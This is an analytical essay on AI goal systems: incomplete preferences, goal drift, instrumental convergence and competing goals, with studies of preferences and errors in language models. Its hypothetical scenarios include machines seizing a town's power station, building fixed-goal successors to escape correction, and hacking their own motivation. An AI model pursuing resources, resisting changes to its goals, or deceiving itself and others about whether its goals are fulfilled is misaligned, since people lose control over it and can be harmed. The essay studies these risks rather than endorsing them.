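Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so the pair's preferences have gaps. Suppose they end up with mushroom 40 per cent of the time and with each of the others 30 per cent of the time. They could agree beforehand that each will sometimes waive his veto, just often enough to shift 10 percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and another 10 from anchovy to pepperoni. Anchovy then stays at 30 per cent, mushroom falls to 30 and pepperoni rises to 40. John's expected value goes from 2.0 to 2.1 and David's from 1.9 to 2.0.

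Both friends gain from the agreement, so Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps of this kind has a reason to fill them, and that doing so makes it a utility maximiser. They present this as an intuitive argument and list several weaknesses. In their model, the friends think ahead when they make the agreement but not when they trade. The friends must also expect the same offers, or they might not find odds that suit them both.

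Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, replied with a formal version of Thornley's policy. The agent looks ahead over whole plans and discards any that is worse than another it could have followed. Petersen proved that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen. It can adopt the pattern of trades that the two friends agreed on and still keep the gaps in its preferences. Petersen compares it to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it prefers hay.

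When an agent meets options it had never thought of, its early choices can restrict its later ones. Petersen proved that this effect has a limit, which depends on how many of the options the agent can't compare. So a machine can avoid waste without a complete ranking, and Omohundro's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise. But the machine can only do this if it remembers the options it has turned down. NARS forgets its own goals, so it could easily forget those options too. Storing a score for each option may be easier for a machine with a poor memory, which gives Omohundro a practical argument for his conclusion.

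### Whether a drifting machine would build a fixed successor

Omohundro expected machines to write out their goals partly because their future versions will make changes too. A machine that wants those changes to serve its present goals needs to state the goals clearly. Otherwise, a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion might turn an agent that loves books into one that burns them.

This suggests a strong reply to Wang and Goertzel. A machine whose goals drift has more to lose than one whose goals are fairly steady, so it has more reason to guard against drift. If it can't stop its own drift, it might build a successor whose goals don't drift and hand over its work. Omohundro thought machines would find workarounds like this. He said that if designers made a machine feel revulsion at altering its own code, it might build other agents to run the altered code for it.

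Suppose a machine has 20 years to restore a forest. Each year's work is worth 1 by its present goals, but every year there is a 10 per cent chance that its goals change permanently to something it now considers worthless. If it carries on, it can expect 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9²⁰, or about 7.9 years of useful work. It could instead spend the first three years building a successor with a fixed goal, which would then work for 17 years. The chance that the machine's own goals last until the successor is finished is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, so this plan is worth about 0.73 × 17 = 12.4, and the machine should build the successor. If the yearly risk is only 1 per cent, carrying on is worth about 18.0 and building a successor about 16.5, so the machine should carry on.

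The longer a drifting machine runs, the more likely it also is to have built a successor with fixed goals. Even a 1 per cent chance each month gives about a 70 per cent chance within ten years. The successor has no matching tendency to start drifting again.

The calculation assumes, however, that the machine can build a mind with stable goals, even though it failed to keep its own goals stable. If Wang is right that every adaptive mind drifts, the successor will either drift too or be too rigid to cope with new situations. The machine must also care now about what happens after its goals change, which a MicroPsi agent that plans only for its active urges would not. A machine with several goals also has to decide which of them to build in, the same bargaining problem the two friends with the pizza faced. The argument is therefore most convincing for a far-sighted machine with one dominant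 goal that is at risk of drifting. The builders described a different kind of machine, though one of theirs might pass through such a stage.

Goertzel and Loosemore also believed that self-modification would lead somewhere in particular, but each had a different destination in mind.

| | Where self-modification leads | What the prediction assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Omohundro | A consistent utility function, written out | The machine judges each change by its present goals and can foresee the results |
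| Goertzel | A dual network, with general values above concrete ones | The way minds tend to organise themselves is stronger than the goals they start with |
| Loosemore | A mass of weak constraints | A machine that finds its reasoning unreliable will also give up the goal it was reasoning about |

Each of them predicted that machines would become the kind of mind his own theory described, and none supported the prediction with an experiment. Omohundro and Loosemore could both be partly right, since a machine could turn itself into a swarm and keep its old goal.

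Omohundro and Goertzel disagree more deeply. Omohundro's argument covers only changes the machine decides to make, while Goertzel worried about changes that build up without a decision. Which of them is right depends on whether the machine's deliberate corrections can keep up with the changes it doesn't notice.

### How well a utility function fits language models

Language models offer some evidence, because nobody gives them a utility function and researchers can ask them thousands of questions. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first.

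They then fitted a utility function that allows for wavering. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the standard normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. If x averages 1.0, y averages 0.4 and each variance is 0.5, the formula gives Φ(0.6), so the model should choose x about 73 per cent of the time.

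The function fitted larger models better. Circular preferences also became rarer and made up less than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three in the largest models. If a model had settled each pair by tossing a coin, a quarter of the sets would have been circular. Mazeika and colleagues reported several related trends:

- Larger models valued a gamble at closer to the average of its possible outcomes, even when they had to work out the probabilities themselves.
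- Larger models tended to value a situation according to what it was likely to lead to. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.
- When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.
- Larger models were more averse to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed.

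Shah's objection has little force against these results. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and two numbers per outcome were enough to predict choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting, so the fitted utilities capture a real regularity rather than just restating the system's program. The last result also resembles the goal preservation that Omohundro predicted, though Mazeika and colleagues point out that a preference against a described change is not the same as resistance to a real one.

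The study's design may make the models' preferences look more complete than they are. A model that must answer "A" or "B" can't report that it doesn't rank the two outcomes. If it doesn't, its answers may split evenly, and the fitted function will treat the outcomes as equally good. The researchers took growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a better test would be to add a small bonus to one option and see whether that settled the choice, as with the flat and the cottage. The study also relied mostly on the models' stated preferences, and an agent can rank outcomes consistently when asked but act quite differently when carrying out a task.

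One finding counts against consistency. GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do, and the curve fitted larger models better. Mazeika and colleagues stressed that such a curve gives considerable weight to the distant future. But it also produces preference reversals. Suppose an agent divides each sum by 1 + 0.5t, where t is the delay in months. It prefers 1,000 dollars now to 1,400 in a month, which it values at 933. If both payments are a year further off, it values them at 143 and 187 and prefers to wait for the larger one. This exposes it to a money pump over time, since it might pay a dollar today for a contract that makes it wait and another dollar next year to get out of it.

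The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that read a quantity from a network's internal activity, to predict the fitted utilities. In larger models, the probes did almost as well as the fitted function. So the network contains information about how the model ranks an outcome, but this doesn't show that the network uses it to choose. To show that it does, researchers would have to change that part of the network's activity and check that the model's choices change as predicted.

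Even then, the ranking might have come from the models' training text. Larger models agreed with one another more closely, and Mazeika and colleagues suspected overlapping training data was the reason. None of the models had lost money through circular preferences and then corrected them. The results therefore support Omohundro's prediction that capable systems look more consistent, but not his explanation of how they get that way.

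### Inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reached what looks like the opposite result by studying mistakes instead of preferences. They wanted to know whether models fail by steadily doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Two hypothetical robots are supposed to stop at a line. One always stops 2 metres past it. The other stops 2 metres past it half the time and 2 metres short the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4, but the first robot's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. The researchers use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for the first robot and 1 for the second.

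The researchers usually gave a model each task at least 30 times. The tasks included difficult science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, and the models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Long attempts were also more inconsistent than short attempts at the same question, although about as accurate, so the extra time that hard questions take doesn't fully explain the pattern.

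The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to keep going there reliably.

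Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably not be pursuing "any stable goal", and they expect the failures to be more like industrial accidents. This seriously challenges the second premise of the risk model, that the machine pursues its goals very effectively. But error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. If a small model has a bias² of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20, its error-incoherence is 50 per cent. A larger model with a bias² of 0.02 and a variance of 0.08 has an error-incoherence of 80 per cent, even though its variance is less than half the smaller model's.

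A system that gives inconsistent answers may still have a consistent aim. A student who guesses differently each time on a hard physics question may want to pass the exam just as much on every attempt. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks whose correct answers, as far as they could tell, matched what the models had been trained to achieve. They warn that if developers train a model towards the wrong objective, the resulting bias could come to dominate as the model improves. Yudkowsky and Bostrom worried about this case.

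Inconsistency may also be fairly easy to reduce. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. A system that checks its work by making many attempts would therefore pursue its aim more steadily, whether the aim was good or bad. This works less well for actions in the world, because a machine can't retry an irreversible action such as draining a lake.

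The two studies are compatible, because a model can rank outcomes consistently when it answers with a single letter and still make erratic errors during a long task. Both used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones can work for much longer. Neither study identifies the process that produces the behaviour. A machine's choices can fit a utility function well even if the machine doesn't contain one, and a program that maximised a written function would still make erratic errors if it planned poorly.

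## Whether many competing goals remove the danger or move it

Omohundro, Bostrom and Muehlhauser mostly reasoned about machines with one final goal. The AGI builders' machines would have many goals competing for control, so the argument that AI would be dangerous may not apply to them. The table compares four of the builders' mechanisms with the argument's five premises, assuming each mechanism works as its designer described.

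| Premise | Derived goals (NARS) | Urges (MicroPsi) | Attention allocation (OpenCog) | Constraint relaxation (Loosemore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The AI has stable final goals | Denies: any goal can fade | Leaves alone: the needs are permanent | Weakens: a neglected goal can lose its influence | Leaves alone: many constraints hold the motives in place |
| 2. It pursues them very effectively | Weakens: goals get in one another's way | Weakens: the agent switches tasks and may avoid hard ones | Leaves alone: well-directed attention makes a system more capable | Leaves alone: Loosemore expected a very powerful machine |
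| 3. Most goals lead to seeking survival and resources | Weakens: other goals can outweigh these | Weakens: some needs can be satisfied | Leaves alone: resources are still useful | Weakens: other constraints can oppose a plan |
| 4. An imprecise statement of values is disastrous | Weakens: no single statement governs the machine | Weakens: other needs limit a badly set one | Leaves alone: a misworded goal can still win attention | Denies: context corrects a literal reading |
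| 5. Designers must get the final goal right beforehand | Denies: later experience matters as much | Leaves alone: designers must choose the needs and weights | Leaves alone: attention doesn't determine what is worth wanting | Weakens: there is no single goal to get right, but the constraints must be right |

Each premise holds for at least one of the four mechanisms. Attention allocation weakens the case for danger least, because it determines what a machine thinks about rather than its goals. Premise 2 is fairly secure, since the builders wanted capable machines and would try to fix one that wasted its effort. The builders' best reply concerns premise 3.

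### Wang's answer to Omohundro

In his AGI-12 paper, Pei Wang agreed that an AGI would very likely derive the goals of protecting itself and acquiring resources, whatever goals its designers gave it. But he called this "only half of the story", because a system with a resource goal also has other goals to consider and need not pursue resources regardless of the consequences. Everyone has some goals that would be dangerous if nothing else mattered to them. Wang concluded that the remedy for both people and machines is to keep such goals from becoming dominant, rather than to prevent them from forming.

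A shopkeeper who wants money doesn't rob the shop next door, because she likes her neighbour, fears prison and thinks theft is wrong. Omohundro's chess robot robs banks because it has no such reasons not to. Omohundro limited his prediction to machines "without explicit goals to the contrary", so he and Wang disagreed less than it seems, since both thought that other goals could restrain the pursuit of resources.

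Simply having more goals doesn't provide that restraint. Suppose a machine at a hospital has four goals: to find new drugs, to answer the doctors' questions, to keep its records safe, and to leave the town's electricity to the town. Taking over the local power station would help each of the first three goals by 2 and hurt the fourth by 5. The total is

2 + 2 + 2 − 5 = 1

so a machine that adds up the effects takes the power station. If only two of its goals had needed electricity, the total would have been −1, and it would have left the station alone. With ten such goals, the total would be 15. Since electricity is useful for almost anything, each new goal is likely to strengthen the case for taking it. Instrumental convergence can therefore make a machine with many goals more dangerous than a machine with few. Competition between goals protects people only if some goal opposes the harm and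 has enough weight.

NARS demands a larger majority. Suppose we treat the same numbers as independent units of evidence, so that the goal of taking the station has 6 units for it and 5 against. Its frequency is 6/11 and its confidence is 11/12, which gives

d = (11/12) × (6/11 − 0.5) + 0.5 ≈ 0.54

With a threshold of 0.8, the goal stays dormant, and it would take eleven goals worth 2 each to activate it. This is an advantage over simple addition. A MicroPsi agent, by contrast, acts on its strongest motive, so a need to protect the town might have no effect if its urge were inactive.

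The protection in NARS fails if the machine leaves the fourth goal out of a decision. Wang himself says that a system with limited resources can't consider all its goals in every decision. Without the fourth goal, there are 6 units of evidence for taking the station and none against, so d rises to 0.93 and the machine acts. Even one such omission could lead to a takeover that people might be unable to reverse.

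Wang's remedy is also hard to reconcile with his account of how goals gain strength. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he describes a system's direction as the "resultant force" of its goals, and says that a goal becomes dominant as the overall result of many events. If no one can determine which goal will dominate, no one can ensure that it won't be the resource goal. In NARS, each independent reason for a derived goal makes it stronger, and a goal of getting more electricity would have more reasons behind it than most other goals.

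### Satisfied needs and protective goals

If goals can be satisfied, a machine gains less from taking more as it gets closer to meeting them. Suppose each of the hospital machine's first three goals is nearly met, with only 1 left to gain. The total is then 3 − 5 = −2, and the machine leaves the station alone, though it gives the town no more weight than before. But if a power cut left those goals far from their targets, the gains might be 4 each and the total 7, so the machine would be most dangerous in an emergency.

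Designers could instead strengthen the goal that protects people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers giving an AI an additional goal of avoiding all unacceptable behaviour. If this goal were specified perfectly, it should minimise the danger from instrumental goals, but designers would face the general problem of specifying goals correctly. If the hospital machine's fourth goal forbade only seizing the power station, the machine might buy the company that owned the station, or frighten the townspeople into using less electricity. Premise 4 therefore applies to the protective goal too.

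Maomei Wang (2025), in *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?*, notes that arguments for instrumental convergence often assume a machine will represent the world much as people do. If it doesn't, it may not seek money, political influence or other familiar kinds of power, which weakens the usual argument for catastrophe. But it may discover kinds of power that nobody has thought of. A protective goal could fail to cover these, just as a lawyer drafting rules against hoarding in 1800 might have covered land, grain and gold, but not radio frequencies.

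A capable machine's model of the world can only be so strange. A machine that predicts events well will presumably learn that it stops working without electricity. The doubt is therefore more persuasive about money or political office than about energy and hardware.

### Goertzel's case against separating goals from minds

Goertzel objected more generally that goals can't in practice be separated from the rest of a mind. In 2012 he offered Muehlhauser an "interdependency thesis" as an alternative to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. It holds that in the real world, a mind's level of intelligence affects which final goals it is likely to have. Goertzel (2015) developed the objection in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name. He wrote that the laws of thermodynamics allow your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, but that nobody worries about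 it. He wanted to know which combinations of intelligence and goals were likely, not which were possible in principle.

Goertzel made a similar complaint about instrumental convergence, Bostrom's claim that certain intermediate goals would be useful for a "wide range" of final goals. He asked whether this meant 10 per cent of them or 0.01 per cent, and thought nobody knew enough to give even a rough figure.

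Goertzel's complaint was fair against the institute's more confident claims. In the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, he recalled Anna Salamon telling his students in 2010 that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. She argued that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly be unfriendly. Goertzel answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. People would give an AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, then raise it carefully. Muehlhauser admitted that the institute had never supported Salamon's strong claim with a clear, formal published argument that satisfied him.

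Yet a mind can be far from random and still go wrong, just as a carefully aimed rocket can miss the moon because of a small error. Interdependence also doesn't show that greater intelligence brings better goals. A mind might outgrow a foolish goal and adopt another that was no better for people. Goertzel doubted that a superintelligence would devote itself to calculating the digits of pi, but a LessWrong reader pointed out that some intelligent people happily spend years on pi.

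In 2015 Goertzel also questioned whether powerful machines would preserve their goals. An AGI free to build any successor it can imagine has more designs to choose from than a rival that builds only successors with its own utility function, so it is more likely to produce a winner. This is a good reason to doubt that competition would favour fixed utility functions. But competition would still favour machines that were good at gaining power, and it would not make them care about people.

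Goertzel didn't expect such a contest. In 2012 he argued that Omohundro's drives would appear only among separate AIs competing for resources, and might not appear in a "mindplex", a network of partly merged minds. Muehlhauser replied that the argument for convergence didn't require competition. The example of the hospital machine supports his point, since the machine has no rivals and seeks the electricity for its own work.

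Goertzel accepted more of the danger model than his criticisms suggest. In his review, he summarised the views of Bostrom and Yudkowsky as six claims. He tended to agree that a human-level AGI with friendly goals would probably abandon them eventually if it could modify itself freely. He partly agreed that a self-modifying superintelligence would most likely end up with goals that had little to do with human values. He disagreed most with the claim that this would quite likely end the human race, and suggested that such a machine might find somewhere else to go and leave us alone.

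That is possible, but he had no more evidence for it than Bostrom had for the alternative, and being unable to estimate a risk is not a reason to think it small. Goertzel proposed learning more by experimenting with less intelligent machines to see when they turned against their makers. He also wanted designers to build machines that were cooperative by nature, and to treat explicit goals as scaffolding for the early stages. In 2024, he proposed his metagoals to manage goal drift.

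### Human-like restraint

Most people want resources but still live together. Morgan Waser (2014), in *Evaluating Human Drives and Needs for a Safe Motivational System*, lists five human drives: self-preservation, rationality, self-improvement, resource collection and community. All except community resemble drives on Omohundro's list. Community restrains the others because people who betray a group lose the safety and help it provides.

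This kind of restraint depends on the machine needing the group. If cooperating with people is worth 10 to a machine and seizing their resources is worth 6, the machine cooperates. Once it can do most of their work itself, cooperation may be worth only 4, and the machine has a reason to stop cooperating.

In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, Mark Waser (2014) wanted restraint that didn't depend on such calculations. He proposed a machine with moral emotions that could overrule its reasoning. The machine couldn't edit these emotions, just as people can't edit their guilt or shame. One unbreakable emotional rule would be not to want to be without peers. The hospital machine lacked this kind of opposing goal, which counts against overwhelming power however the machine gets it.

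Waser argued in 2008 that any sufficiently far-sighted intelligence would cooperate anyway, since selfishness works only until "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". Fox and Shulman responded in 2010 by asking what would happen if the AI were too powerful for people to threaten. Waser thought sociability would still win eventually, because many different minds together do better than one immense mind. But he conceded that a badly designed machine could be sociopathic "for long enough to be a problem".

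Waser's proposal therefore brings back premise 5, with emotions in place of a final goal, because designers would have to get the emotions right and keep the machine from changing them. He objected that Yudkowsky's single supergoal might contradict itself, or that an accident or an attacker might replace it. The same could happen to an emotion, though a machine with several would keep some protection if one failed. Waser also wanted the machine's morality to make no distinction between human and artificial selves. He thought it was selfish to always put humanity first, so even a machine that worked as he intended might sometimes put other minds before us.

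### Safeguards that work against each other

Herd, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, compared hard-wired goals with a motivation system modelled on the brain. They described four ways in which a machine's effective goals might change:

- Motivation drift: the machine comes to want different things, as people learn to like mushrooms.
- Representation drift: it comes to understand its goals differently, as when someone decides that cows count as pets and deserve the same protection.
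- Motivation hacking: it deliberately edits its own motivation system to make satisfaction easier.
- Representation hacking: it deliberately makes its goals seem fulfilled, for instance by simulating cute rabbits instead of looking after real ones.

In people, something that reliably predicts a reward can become rewarding in itself, as money does. This is close to Wang's goal alienation, but Herd and colleagues thought it could also protect good values. For example, a Christian who loses her faith may go on helping the poor, which she first did to obey God. Herd and colleagues read Loosemore's proposal as a variant of the same idea, in which so many concepts carry motivational value that a change in any one matters little.

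Designers can prevent motivation drift by hard-wiring a goal, which also makes the machine less likely to hack its own motives. But a change in how the machine understands that goal could then be catastrophic. Even a goal of maximising diamonds might go wrong if the machine learned about quarks and revised its idea of a diamond. A brain-like system greatly reduces this risk, but its motives may drift and it may hack them. Herd and colleagues concluded that each design avoids some kinds of goal change by making others worse.

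They also noted that the usual remedy for motivation hacking, judging each predicted result by the machine's current goals, takes far more computation than relying on learned associations. As a compromise, they let associations guide the machine's thoughts but required this check before it acted. They gave no experimental results, so the compromise may not work in practice.

Herd and colleagues thought that most people, given almost unlimited power, would probably use it to help others. If so, copying human motivation into an AI would be fairly likely to turn out well. The record of absolute rulers is less encouraging, though the people who gain such power are not a random sample.

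### Balances that nobody fully controls

When goals restrain one another, safety depends on the balance between them. In the hospital example, the machine would leave the power station alone if taking it hurt the fourth goal by 7 instead of 5. An inspector who could read these numbers might spot the problem in time. NARS and MicroPsi store such numbers, although those in NARS keep changing. In Loosemore's swarm, no single unit would record how much weight the machine gave the town, so the inspector would have to infer it from behaviour. Nobody would want to run the most informative test, which would be to give the machine a real chance to take the station.

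Learning from experience makes a system's goals harder to inspect. Two copies of NARS could start with the same program and instructions, spend a year in different hospitals, and end up with different goals. Testing one would reveal little about the other. Teachers can provide good experiences, as Goertzel hoped, but careless users and malicious people will provide experiences too.

Goals that stay open to change also help, because developers can keep teaching a machine that doesn't defend its goals. That makes premise 5 much less pressing. However, a thief could teach the machine too, and it might later form goals that it does defend, or build a successor with fixed goals.

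Even if people knew exactly what a good machine should want, building that knowledge into the machine would be a further problem. Yudkowsky's design has a place for it, and Bach's designers could turn some of it into needs. NARS would accept it as an input goal but might later forget it. A swarm would have to learn it through many constraints, and its designers might be unable to confirm that it had. Muehlhauser had a similar worry about reinforcement learners.

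### Managing instrumental goals

In *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, Fourie (2025) argues that people should manage instrumental goals instead of expecting to eliminate them. Fourie starts from Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which means that something is needed only for a given purpose, as bricks and beams are needed to build a house. Similarly, a system with a long-term purpose and limited resources may need to acquire more, even if nobody told it to.

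Even a machine with only one goal of its own can be subject to several competing purposes, because these can come from different people. The developers who train a system may reward long-term planning, while the company that uses it may run it where resources are scarce. Neither wants the system to seek resources, but their choices together may make it necessary.

An agent can need resources without wanting as many as possible, just as a builder with enough bricks can stop buying them. Fourie's argument therefore supports a limited desire for resources, closer to a MicroPsi need than to a maximiser's unlimited desire.

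One of Fourie's suggestions is to shorten the period over which AI systems plan. Suppose the hospital machine would lose 5 at the start by taking over the power station and then gain 2 a month. Over two months, the total is 4 − 5 = −1, and over three months it is 6 − 5 = 1. A machine that looks only two months ahead leaves the station alone, whatever its goals are. But many useful projects, such as drug trials, also have early losses and later gains. The machine would reject those too, so its owners would have a reason to lengthen its horizon again.
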